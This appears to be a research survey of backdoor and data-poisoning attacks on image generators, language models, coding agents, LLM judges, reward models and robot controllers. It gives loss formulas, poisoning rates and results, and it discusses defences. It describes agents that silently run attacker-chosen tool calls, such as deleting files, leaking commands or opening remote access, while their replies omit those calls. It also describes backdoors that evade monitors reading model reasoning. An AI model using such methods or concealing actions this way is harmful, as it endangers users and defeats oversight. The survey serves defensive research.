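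BadDiffusion's backdoor can fail when people replace the original thousand-step procedure with a faster one, as they often do. In one of the stop-sign settings, at a poisoning rate of 10%, three faster procedures almost eliminated the payload, with an error of about 0.13, compared with 0.009 for the original procedure and 0.148 for a model with no backdoor. Based on the derivation, this is probably because $k_t$ makes up for the missing term in one particular denoising step, and other procedures use the network's prediction differently. Forcing the estimated picture back into the valid range of pixel values at every step also suppressed the payload and hardly changed the FID. Chou and colleagues expected more advanced attacks to get around that defence.

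### Backdoors in text-to-image models

In a text-to-image model, the trigger can be in the prompt instead of the noise. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which guides the denoiser. An attacker can tamper with either the encoder or the denoiser.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, attacked the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator. Their method resembles the copied GAN. The attacker keeps the clean encoder $E$ fixed, trains a copy $\tilde E$, and minimises

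$$\mathbb{E}_w\; d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big) \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_v\; d\big(E(q^*),\,\tilde E(v\oplus\tau)\big),$$

where $d$ measures how different two embeddings are, $w$ is an ordinary prompt, $v\oplus\tau$ is a prompt with the trigger inserted, and $q^*$ is the attacker's own prompt. Ordinary prompts keep their embeddings. A prompt with the trigger gets the embedding of $q^*$, and the untouched denoiser then draws what $q^*$ describes. In a milder version, $q^*$ is the user's prompt with one word replaced, which changes a single attribute of the picture.

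The attacker needs a collection of English sentences but no pictures, and planting one backdoor took less than two minutes. A trigger can be a letter from another alphabet that looks the same as a Latin one to a person but gives the encoder a different token. Users would rarely type such a letter, so Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker could offer a prompt-improvement tool that inserts it. Many image generators and image-search systems use the same encoder without retraining it, so one poisoned encoder could end up in several products. Developers can also use the method to make an encoder ignore words for nudity or violence.

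An attacker who changes only the encoder can choose among the pictures that the denoiser already draws in response to some prompt. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, considered this too limited and attacked the denoiser of Stable Diffusion. They kept a frozen clean copy $\hat\epsilon$ as a teacher and used the loss

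$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c)\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{trigger}}) - \hat\epsilon(x_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\|^2 .$$

To make a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats, the attacker takes pictures of cats and edits their captions, changing "cat" to "dog" and adding the trigger. The attacker then trains the new denoiser, given the edited caption, to match the clean denoiser's prediction for the original caption. This took 500 captioned pictures, including 250 of dogs that were used to preserve normal behaviour. A style payload works the same way. The clean denoiser could not provide a suitable target for a patch in the corner of the picture, so Zhai and colleagues trained on pictures with the patch pasted in.

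| Payload | ASR | FID without trigger (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in the corner (three patches) | 88.5% to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| One object replaced by another (two pairs) | 65.8% and 73.0% | 12.75 and 12.95 |
| Changed style (three styles) | 60.1% to 75.7% | 13.16 to 13.25 |

The denoiser learned to add patches faster and more reliably than it learned to change an object or style. Changing an object or style could still do more damage, as with the subtle payload in the earlier example. Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to count successful attacks, so the success rates include the classifiers' mistakes.

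The dog-to-cat backdoor also turned "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had never occurred in the poisoned captions, because the model had linked the backdoor to the meaning of "dog". When the trigger was a phrase of ordinary words, prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch. The researchers fixed this by adding prompts with part of the phrase, or with the whole phrase in the wrong place, to the training examples for which the model had to produce normal images. Selectivity is how much more often the exact trigger produces the payload than similar control strings do. In this experiment, the attacker had to train the model on these near misses to make the backdoor selective.

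These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and use early versions of Stable Diffusion. The attacks in *Tuning Just Enough*, described earlier, are more recent.

### The training objective of a language model

In the attacks above, the attacker writes the loss. Someone who only slips documents into a language model's training data can't do that. The developer trains on everything with the usual next-token loss, which penalises the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. If a share $\rho$ of the documents is poisoned, that loss is

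$$L(\theta) = -(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\sum_n \log p_\theta(w_n\mid w_{<n})\Big] \;-\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\Big[\sum_n \log p_\theta(w_n\mid w_{<n})\Big],$$

where $w_{<n}$ stands for all the tokens before $w_n$. It has the same two parts as the image attacks, with the poisoning rate in place of $\lambda$. The developer has no idea that the loss has two parts.

A poisoned document might begin like any other, then contain the trigger, and continue with the payload. Let $h$ be the text up to some point. The predictions that make the loss as small as possible are

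$$p(w\mid h) = \big(1-\pi(h)\big)\,p_{\text{clean}}(w\mid h) + \pi(h)\,p_{\text{poisoned}}(w\mid h),$$

where $\pi(h)$ is the share of poisoned documents among all the training documents that begin with $h$. Before the trigger, poisoned documents look like clean ones, so $\pi(h)$ is about $\rho$, and most of them continue with ordinary text anyway. After a trigger that no clean document contains, $\pi(h)$ is 1 and the model should produce the payload. This is the result of Wang and colleagues from the previous section, applied one token at a time.

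A common phrase makes a much worse trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase occurs in 10,000 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. Then $\pi$ is 250/10,250, and a model that had learned its data perfectly would produce the payload about one time in 40. The attacker would need far more poisoned documents or a rarer phrase.

No real model reaches this ideal. Most strings of text appear in a model's training data once or never, and the model predicts them using weights it also uses for similar strings. The payload can therefore leak to inputs that only resemble the trigger, as it did with the partial phrases in the image generator, and researchers can only find out how much it leaks by measuring it.

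### Strings, topics and combinations

The simplest trigger for a language model is a fixed string. Researchers like it because a program can insert it into any prompt, and an attacker can make it as rare as the argument above requires. But a defender who suspects a particular string can search the training data for it, and a reviewer may notice a strange string. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, however. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model a response to a secret prompt when neither appears in the training data.

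A topic-based trigger depends on what the text is about rather than on particular words. For example, researchers have made models change their behaviour when a prompt discusses events that happened after deployment. Such a backdoor stays inactive during tests before release because those events haven't happened yet. Writing style and sentence structure can also serve as triggers. Ordinary users can set off a topic-based backdoor without the attacker's help, so it can reach many people. However, clean documents usually discuss the topic too, which lowers $\pi(h)$, and topics have vague boundaries, which makes false triggers more likely.

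A composite trigger has several parts and should work only when all of them are present. Souly and colleagues describe one whose parts are spread across the instruction and the text it refers to. The parts can be ordinary words, because the combination is rare even if each part isn't. If each of three words occurred independently in one prompt in 1,000, all three would occur together in one in a billion. Real words don't occur independently, so an attacker would have to avoid words that belong to the same subject. The attacker also has to include training examples that contain only some of the parts and continue normally, or the model may respond to a single part. Some composite triggers are also designed to pass through distillation, which the section on distilled language models covers.

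### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training usually set the amount of poisoned data as a fixed percentage of the training set. In one that Souly and colleagues cite, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. If attacks required a fixed percentage, the growth of training sets would protect large models.

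Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

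Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. The attack amounts to denial of service, since the model outputs useless gibberish whenever the trigger is present. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when the tokens in a text are improbable, and an increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged.

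The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was about the same across model sizes, even though this share fell more than twentyfold. With 500 documents, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models.

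Wang and colleagues had left open what happens when the poisoning rate shrinks as the dataset grows. Their bound on the error for triggered inputs was of the order of $r_{\text{poisoned}}/\rho$. With $k$ poisoned documents out of $N$, the rate is $\rho = k/N$. If the model's error on the whole mixture fell in proportion to $1/N$, say as $c/N$, the bound would become

$$\frac{c/N}{k/N} = \frac{c}{k},$$

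and only the number of poisoned documents would matter. Language models improve more slowly than that as their data grow, so the bound leaves room for the attack to weaken. In these experiments it did not. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

In those runs, model size and the amount of data mostly grew together. To separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the poisoning rate, the researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% and found that the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same training batches. The researchers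 suspect that the number of weight updates involving poison also matters.

A further test shows that the figure of 250 does not apply to every attack. The researchers gave Pythia batches made up entirely of poisoned examples at three different points in its training. The language switch worked reliably after four batches, or about 4,000 examples, regardless of how much clean text had come before. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because packing the poison so densely is inefficient and the payload is a language switch rather than gibberish. The experiments support the claim that the required number of poisoned examples hardly grows with the dataset, but that number has to be measured for each payload and each way of mixing in the poison.

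The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. To teach this distinction, they matched every harmful request that had the trigger and a compliant answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR) for a given number of poisoned examples. The fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests that came without the trigger or with a similar-looking string. The researchers got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

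An attacker who publishes web pages could realistically produce a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training data. But the model has to be trained on 250 of the attacker's documents, so an attacker who doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, or what the filters will remove, would have to publish more. A document that ends in several hundred random tokens is also easier to filter out than a well-written false article.

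The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to the many far larger models now in use is an extrapolation. Gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads that researchers can measure without later training. Souly and colleagues left open whether complex payloads, such as harmful actions by an agent in a particular situation, need more examples, and whether that number would also stay constant.

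Developers also train a language model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the attacker had mixed in the poison. An appendix reports that the backdoors from pre-training did not persist through post-training, but that test used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models, and the paper leaves open what realistic safety training would do. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues found that denial-of-service backdoors persisted but most backdoors for harmful requests did not. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which the section on fine-tuning covers, found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but it studied backdoors planted after pre-training.

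## When another program acts on the output

Most of the experiments so far end when the model produces its payload, which would have no effect until a person looked at the picture or read the text. When a program takes the output instead, the payload can be a picture that looks normal, a single digit or a valid command. Whether the payload does harm depends on what the program checks and what it can do.

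### A backdoored purifier

One defence against adversarial examples, known as adversarial purification, is to clean every image before the classifier receives it. The operator adds enough noise to mask the attacker's small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls diffusion models a natural choice for this because they generate images so well. Training a diffusion model is expensive, so operators often download one.

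Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, studied what happens when the downloaded purifier has a backdoor. Their attack, DIFF2, starts with the trigger, a faint pattern $r$ that covers the whole picture. A triggered picture is

$$x_r = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\, r,$$

and a weight $\alpha$ of about 0.06 gave the best balance between strength and visibility. The attacker doesn't know which classifier the operator uses, so they compute $r$ on a substitute of their own, called the surrogate, until it misreads most pictures that contain the pattern. The trigger is therefore itself an adversarial perturbation, and an honest purifier would wash it out.

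In the second stage, the attacker trains the purifier to leave the pattern alone, using the loss

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon^* - \epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are the clean and triggered pictures after $t$ steps of noise, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^*$ are the noise added to each. Both terms are the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. The purifier learns that pictures with the pattern are normal pictures too, and it restores the pattern along with everything else.

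BadDiffusion required an altered training target, so the attacker had to control the training code. DIFF2 does not need an altered target, so an attacker can also plant the backdoor by adding triggered pictures to the data an operator uses for fine-tuning. The classifier misclassified 41.5% of triggered pictures at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, and 74.9% at a rate of 1%.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. PGD and AutoAttack are standard methods for making adversarial examples.

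| Result after purification | Clean purifier | Backdoored purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on PGD examples | 86.3% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on AutoAttack examples | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Triggered pictures misread | 11.6% | 81.7% |
| Triggered pictures put in the attacker's category | 10.4% | 78.4% |

The two baselines in the last rows are about what one would expect with no attack, because the classifier already misreads 10.8% of ordinary pictures and one picture in ten belongs to the attacker's category. An operator who tested the backdoored purifier on the attacks it should stop would see a loss of about two percentage points and probably accept it.

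The attack's success depended on the surrogate. A pattern computed on one convolutional network carried over well to other convolutional networks. On a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, only 10.4% of triggered pictures ended up in the chosen category, no better than the baseline. Adding a vision transformer to the surrogates raised that share to 36.5%.

In this design the purifier lets through an attack that it should have stopped. Li and colleagues also tried a version in which the purifier creates the attack. They used a small, non-adversarial patch as the trigger and trained the purifier to add an adversarial perturbation whenever it found the patch. The classifier then misread 87.3% of triggered pictures, so an operator would have been safer without the purifier. But training often collapsed, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, because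 the purifier had to return clean pictures unchanged and alter triggered ones, and the two tasks interfered. The drop in accuracy also makes an operator more likely to notice this version than the first.

Some operators want a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. In randomised smoothing, the operator adds random noise to many copies of a picture, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. If the leading category has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, then no perturbation of length less than

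$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change that answer, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the answer is correct and $R$ exceeds a chosen radius. At a radius of 0.5, the backdoor lowered it from 59.8% to 8.7% on triggered pictures, but only from 61.4% to 59.8% on ordinary ones. The theorem still holds for the backdoored system. It guarantees that pictures close to a given picture get the same answer, and for a triggered picture that answer can be wrong.

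Li and colleagues examined several defences, one of which forces the purified picture to stay close to the original. This can't do much against a purifier that already changes the picture too little, and the attack still succeeded 85.6% of the time. The tighter of two limits on the change also badly weakened the purifier, leaving an accuracy of 33.4% on adversarial examples.

Training the classifier itself on adversarial examples worked better. It then misclassified 22% to 28% of triggered pictures, not far above its ordinary error rate, which had risen to between 18% and 27%. An attacker who expected this defence could bring the error rate on triggered pictures back up to between 50% and 62% by using a surrogate trained the same way and a stronger pattern. The researchers argue that Elijah, an existing detector for backdoored diffusion models, would miss DIFF2 because the detector looks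 for triggers in the starting noise and for a single repeated output.

The paper also proposes a test for backdoored purifiers, in which the defender adds noise to clean pictures until almost nothing of them remains, lets the purifier rebuild them, and classifies the results. With that much noise, clean and triggered pictures are nearly identical, so a backdoored purifier may rebuild clean pictures with the trigger in them, and the classifier will put many of those in one category. On ten clean and ten backdoored purifiers, the test separated the two groups well when the attack had a target category. The groups overlapped when the attack sought any wrong answer, and the test gives no clear signal for triggers like the patch.

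The researchers built all these pipelines themselves and fed images containing the trigger directly into the purifier. They did not attack a deployed system, where compression or a camera might damage such a faint pattern.

### Code that enters software

When a model writes code, the trigger can be in the project before a programmer asks for help. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes triggers in dead code, which never runs because its conditions are never met. Tests that run the program therefore won't reveal the trigger, but the model reads it with the rest of the file.

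In an attack on a code-completion model, the payload is a suggestion that works but has a security hole. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier studies in which attackers poisoned training data so that the models would suggest insecure code in contexts the attackers chose. In one of these attacks, TrojanPuzzle, the poisoned examples omit parts of the insecure code but the model still produces all of it, so searching the training data for the complete payload would find nothing. The paper's own attack puts the backdoor in a sparse autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, and developers can also use it to steer the model.

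Insecure code can compile and pass its tests. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test suite catches wrong results only in the cases it covers. For example, a function that puts a user's raw input into a database query returns the right records for normal input and fails only when someone enters a fragment of a query. Unless a security scanner or a human reviewer recognises the pattern, the build system will package and ship the function.

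A backdoor may need very little poisoned data. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* found that the attack success rate stayed high even when less than 0.01% of the training examples were poisoned. But the models in that study write short descriptions of code, and insecure code may be harder to plant. Experiments on a model's suggestions also don't show how many of them would get past tests and review.

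The consequences also depend on whether the company can fix the product afterwards. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) proposes a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The defence acts while the model is generating code, on the grounds that hardware flaws are hard to patch.

### Agents whose tool calls run at once

A programmer has a chance to review suggested code before using it, but a coding agent acts without waiting for that review. It works through a harness, a program that gives the model its task and a list of tools, runs the tools the model selects, and returns the results. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. The harness checks that the call has the right format and then executes it, often with the user's own permissions.

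*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents backdoors whose payload is such a call. In its example, a user asks the agent to find leftover to-do notes in a project. The agent searches the files, and the result contains the trigger. The model then issues two calls, one that continues the search and one that the attacker chose. The harness runs both, and the agent's final reply mentions only the notes. The paper tests three payloads: one deletes the project's files, one reports every later command to the attacker, and one lets the attacker connect to the machine.

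Their attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on recorded coding sessions. Both are small enough to run on a user's own computer. Every poisoned session had a matching session that lacked the trigger and continued normally. The researchers suspected that without these matching sessions, the model might learn to produce the payload after any tool result.

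The higher of the two poisoning rates put the backdoor in a quarter of the training sessions. At that rate, the payload ran and had its effect in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials on five open-source projects that were not in the training data, depending on the model and payload. The false trigger rate was zero in five of the six combinations and 5% in the other. With half as many poisoned sessions, success on these projects dropped to between 32.7% and 63.4%, although it was above 85% on tasks like those used in training. An ASR measured on familiar tasks can therefore greatly exceed the rate an attacker would achieve on an unfamiliar project. Both poisoning rates are realistic only for an attacker who runs the fine-tuning, as this one does.

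The attack's success rate also varied by harness. All the poisoned sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, where the attack succeeded in 97.0% of trials with the smaller model and 91.0% with the larger one. In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. In OpenAI's Codex they were lower, at 37.3% and 63.0%, probably because Codex expects commands in a different form.

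An attacker can also exploit this dependence. Syros and colleagues trained the model to attack only if the harness offered a particular tool that comes with Claude Code. The larger model then executed the payload in 95.0% of triggered trials when the tool was available, and in none when they removed it or switched to Pi. A company that screened the model in one harness and deployed it in another could miss the backdoor even if its test inputs contained the exact trigger.

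These models reason in text before they act, and the reasoning in the poisoned sessions explicitly mentioned the trigger. When the researchers removed those mentions, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who read the reasoning could therefore have caught this version of the attack. Reading the reasoning may not catch future versions, since the paper cites a study by Severi and colleagues in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its reasoning looked entirely benign.

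The harnesses and the five projects were real, but the researchers ran everything in sandboxes, which are isolated environments, and attacked no actual users.

### Judges and reward models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, and this judge may output only a number from 1 to 5. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker whose only goal is to control that number.

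The attacker enters their own model, the candidate, in the evaluation. They train it to put a marker in every answer, which triggers the judge's backdoor and earns the answer a high score. The candidate answered 80 standard questions. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers had fine-tuned on a public set of graded answers, 10% of which were poisoned. When the marker was a rare word, the results depended on what the attacker could do to the judge's training data.

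| What the attacker controls | Mean score before | Mean score after | Answers with top score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, not its grade | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and grade | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Text, grade and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, a separate judge, gave the same answers about 1.6 on average. The first row shows a clean-label attack, in which an attacker might publish good answers that contain the marker and hope that someone collects them. This attack raised the score by a full point when the marker was the rare word, but lowered it slightly when the marker was a writing style or a sentence structure. An attacker with full control needed much less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the backdoored judge still gave the top score 81.2% of the time.

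It is unclear whether the judge's owner would notice the poisoning. Before poisoning, the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini for only 42.5% of the answers, and after poisoning this figure rose or fell by 10 percentage points or more in many settings. These changes are hard to interpret because there were only 80 questions and GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too.

Tong and colleagues also attacked two components that classify or rank text inside a running system. The first was a guardrail, a small model that screens out harmful prompts. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised the share of harmful prompts that it labelled safe from 45.0% to 82.9% (the abstract gives 89%). The second was a reranker, which selects the documents a language model reads before answering a question. It put the attacker's document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% in the clean condition.

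Scores can do more lasting damage when a developer trains another model to maximise them. The judge then serves as a reward model. Suppose that the developer also penalises the new model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, with a weight $\beta$. The model that best balances the two is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the backdoor adds $\Delta$ points to every answer with the marker, the odds of producing such an answer grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Taking the 3.4-point increase from the last row and setting $\beta$ to 1 for illustration, the factor is about 30. A marker that the model used in one answer in 100 would then appear in about 23 of 100. One that it used in one answer in a million would still be very rare, and in practice the model might never try it during training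 and so never collect the reward.

By this argument, rare words are good triggers for inflating scores but would spread poorly into a model trained on those scores, and a writing style would spread more easily. An attacker who controlled both text and grades could use a style to get the top score 85.0% of the time, although the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell by nearly 19 points. Tong and colleagues did not train a model on the corrupted scores, so the claim that a style would spread more easily remains a prediction.

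According to *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), one earlier attack tampered with the human ratings used to train a reward model, and the language model trained with that reward model then behaved maliciously whenever a certain word occurred. Another attack made the trained model's answers much longer when the trigger was present. Some developers now replace the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. The paper reports that this setup is also vulnerable, because adding a small amount of poisoned data to the training tasks was enough to plant a trigger that switches off the model's refusals.

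### Agents that relay each other's messages

The marked answer and the backdoored judge form a chain of two models, but a group of agents could form a longer one. One agent plans, another searches, and a third writes code, each reading what the previous one wrote. In *Kerkoporta*, file names and file contents triggered the coding agents' backdoors, and agents can also write files. A payload that included the trigger could therefore activate a backdoor in the next agent.

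For a trigger to pass along a chain of agents and activate a backdoor in a later one, it must survive every handover, and the receiving agent must have a matching backdoor. If each agent preserves the trigger with probability $q$, it survives $k$ handovers with probability $q^k$. Agents that copy text word for word might have a $q$ of 0.95, which gives 77% after five handovers. If they summarise instead and $q$ is 0.5, this falls to 3%. A trigger based on a topic would probably survive summarising better than a rare string, because a summary is meant to keep the topic.

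Suppose that an activated agent broadcasts its message to $m$ others with the same backdoor, and each of them activates and passes the trigger on with probability $s$. One activation then leads to $ms$ new ones on average, and the backdoor keeps spreading if $ms$ is above 1. With ten recipients, $s$ only has to be above 10%. Many groups of agents run copies of a single model, so one poisoned download could give every agent in a group the same backdoor.

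These figures are invented. *BadJudge* measured a chain of two models, both built by the same researchers, and *Kerkoporta* tested agents one at a time. Neither experiment shows how large $q$ or $s$ would be in a working group of agents, so the case for long relays rests on inference.

### Models that drive robots

A vision-language-action model controls a robot. It takes a camera picture and an instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and produces a stream of small movements. Each movement is seven numbers: three for change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

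*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three such models and added a new one, BackdoorVLA, that makes the robot carry out a whole task the attacker chooses. The trigger combines an ordinary object in the camera's view with a phrase in the instruction. The researchers poisoned 4% of the training data and replaced the correct movements in those demonstrations with those of a different task.

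In simulation, the robot completed the attacker's task in 75.4% of triggered trials with OpenVLA, 51.6% with SpatialVLA and 48.2% with π0-fast, for an average of 58.4%. The rates varied widely between sets of tasks. With OpenVLA, the rate was 100% on one set and 19.2% on another.

Making a robot fail is much easier. BadVLA, an earlier backdoor that only disrupts the task, succeeded in more than 98% of trials on all three models. That figure counts every failed task as a success, including tasks the robot would have failed without the attack, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, an attack that requires the robot to complete a long sequence can go wrong at any step, just as an ordinary task can.

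This study includes a physical test, unlike most of the evidence on run-time attacks. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials on a real robot arm running π0-fast. The normal task was to put a cup on a plate. With a blue cube on the table and the phrase in the instruction, the attack was meant to make the arm pick up a piece of fried chicken instead and either put it on the plate or throw it away, depending on which of two backdoored models controlled the arm.

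### What each interface can stop

The receiving program differs in each of these cases, and so does the check it makes before it acts.

| Receiving program | Usual check | Harm the check prevents | Harm that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier behind a purifier | Picture has the right size | Almost none | Wrong label |
| Build system | Code compiles and passes tests | Broken functions | Working code with a security hole |
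| Agent harness | Call matches a tool's format | Malformed calls, tools not on the list | Any harmful call in the right format |
| Training program that uses scores | Score is on the scale | Anything except a wrong score | Inflated score |
| Robot controller | Movement is within range | Impossible movements | Normal movements for the wrong task |

A fixed output format limits the kind of harm a backdoor can do. A judge that can return only a number from 1 to 5 can't delete files, even if it is poisoned. But a payload that fits the format still passes through unchanged. Tool formats may help the attacker, because several harnesses accept similar calls and one backdoor can work in all of them. The lower success rate in Codex came from an accidental mismatch, and an attacker who wanted to target Codex users could train on Codex sessions. BackdoorVLA's simulated payloads came from the same benchmark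 as the normal tasks, so a check on individual movements would have found nothing unusual.

Tests catch payloads that interfere with the task. In *Kerkoporta*, the payload that deleted the project ended the task and would have been obvious, but only after the damage was done. The other two payloads ran alongside the user's work, which the agent then finished. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) shows that checking only the result helps little. Itרtrained a backdoored agent further on 200 clean customer-service tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. The agent's success rate rose from 35.4% to 44.6%, while the ASR stayed at 99.7%. To catch a payload that leaves the result intact, a test has to look for the harm itself, such as a known type of security hole or an unexpected network connection.

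Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage even if the payload isn't recognised. An agent without network access can't send its user's commands to an attacker, and one that works on a copy of a project can't destroy the original. But the permissions have to be narrow. Permission to use a command line covers almost everything the computer can do, and *AGENTQ* (2026) describes earlier work in which backdoored agents leaked sensitive information through calls that looked legitimate. Syros and colleagues recommend sandboxes and minimal permissions but did not measure how much harm either would have prevented.

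They also left out sessions in which a person intervenes, so their success rates apply only to agents that run unattended. Human approval can stop a harmful call only if the person sees the call itself before the harness runs it. Approving the agent's final reply would not help in the to-do notes example, because the reply left out the second call. Even someone who sees every call may let a harmful one through when approving dozens of commands an hour. A robot's movements are too small and too frequent for anyone to approve one by one, so its operator has to rely on limits that hold whatever the model produces, such as a cap on the arm's force or a fence around the area it can reach.

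## Image generators that supply training data

A backdoor can also spread when a generator's pictures are used to train another model, as happened with the golf-ball classifier. In experiments with other triggers and generators, the backdoor sometimes transferred almost completely and sometimes failed to transfer, depending mostly on what the trigger looked like and how many of the generated pictures contained it. Text generators can also pass on backdoors, as the next section explains.

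### From a marked class to a backdoored classifier

Lu and colleagues (December 2025, revised February 2026) divide the golf-ball attack into three stages: training the generator on marked pictures of one class, generating pictures of every class, and training the classifier on real and generated pictures together. The first stage needs no unusual loss function if the attacker trains from scratch, because the generator is only learning what golf balls look like in the attacker's data. In the last stage, the mark appears only in pictures labeled "golf ball", so the classifier learns to use both the mark and the ball to predict that label.

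How much of the user's data this poisons is easy to work out. The infection rate is the share of generated training data that contains the attacker's content. If a share $c$ of the generated pictures belongs to the marked class and a share $f$ of those carries the mark, the infection rate is $cf$. If generated pictures make up a share $s$ of the whole training set, the poisoning rate is

$$\rho = s\,c\,f .$$

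In the main experiment, half the training set was synthetic, and the attacker had marked every synthetic image in one of the ten classes. Marked images therefore made up 5% of the training set (0.5 × 0.1 × 1). Marking half the synthetic images in that class lowers the share to 2.5%. With a thousand classes and the same mixture of real and synthetic images, fully marking one class would give a share of 0.05%.

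### Which triggers get through

Lu and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on CIFAR-10 and compared two ways of poisoning a classifier at the same rate. One method added triggered photographs directly to the classifier's training data, and the other used the generator to supply the triggered images.

The researchers took four triggers from earlier clean-label attacks. SIG lays regular stripes over the whole picture. LC combines a faint patch with changes that make the object harder to recognise, so the classifier has to rely on the patch. Narcissus is a noise-like pattern, computed to resemble the features a classifier uses to recognise the target class. COMBAT uses a neural network to compute a different faint pattern for every picture. The researchers also made their own variant, U-COMBAT, which averages these patterns into one for the class.

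| Trigger | Whole class marked: ASR by direct poisoning | Whole class marked: ASR through generator | Half the class marked: ASR by direct poisoning | Half the class marked: ASR through generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.80% | 99.61% | 91.43% | 76.30% |
| LC | 67.27% | 72.19% | 36.18% | 14.13% |
| Narcissus | 98.79% | 63.29% | 97.88% | 58.61% |
| COMBAT | 97.72% | 75.03% | 93.28% | 63.51% |
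| U-COMBAT | 97.72% | 79.80% | 93.28% | 65.22% |

The stripes lost none of their effect when passed through the generator, while Narcissus, the strongest trigger by direct poisoning, lost more than a third. Marking only half the class weakened the attack more through the generator than by direct poisoning. SIG lost 23 points through the generator and 5 by direct poisoning. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator learning from both marked and unmarked examples, which would make it reproduce the mark less consistently, but they did not count how many generated pictures carried the mark.

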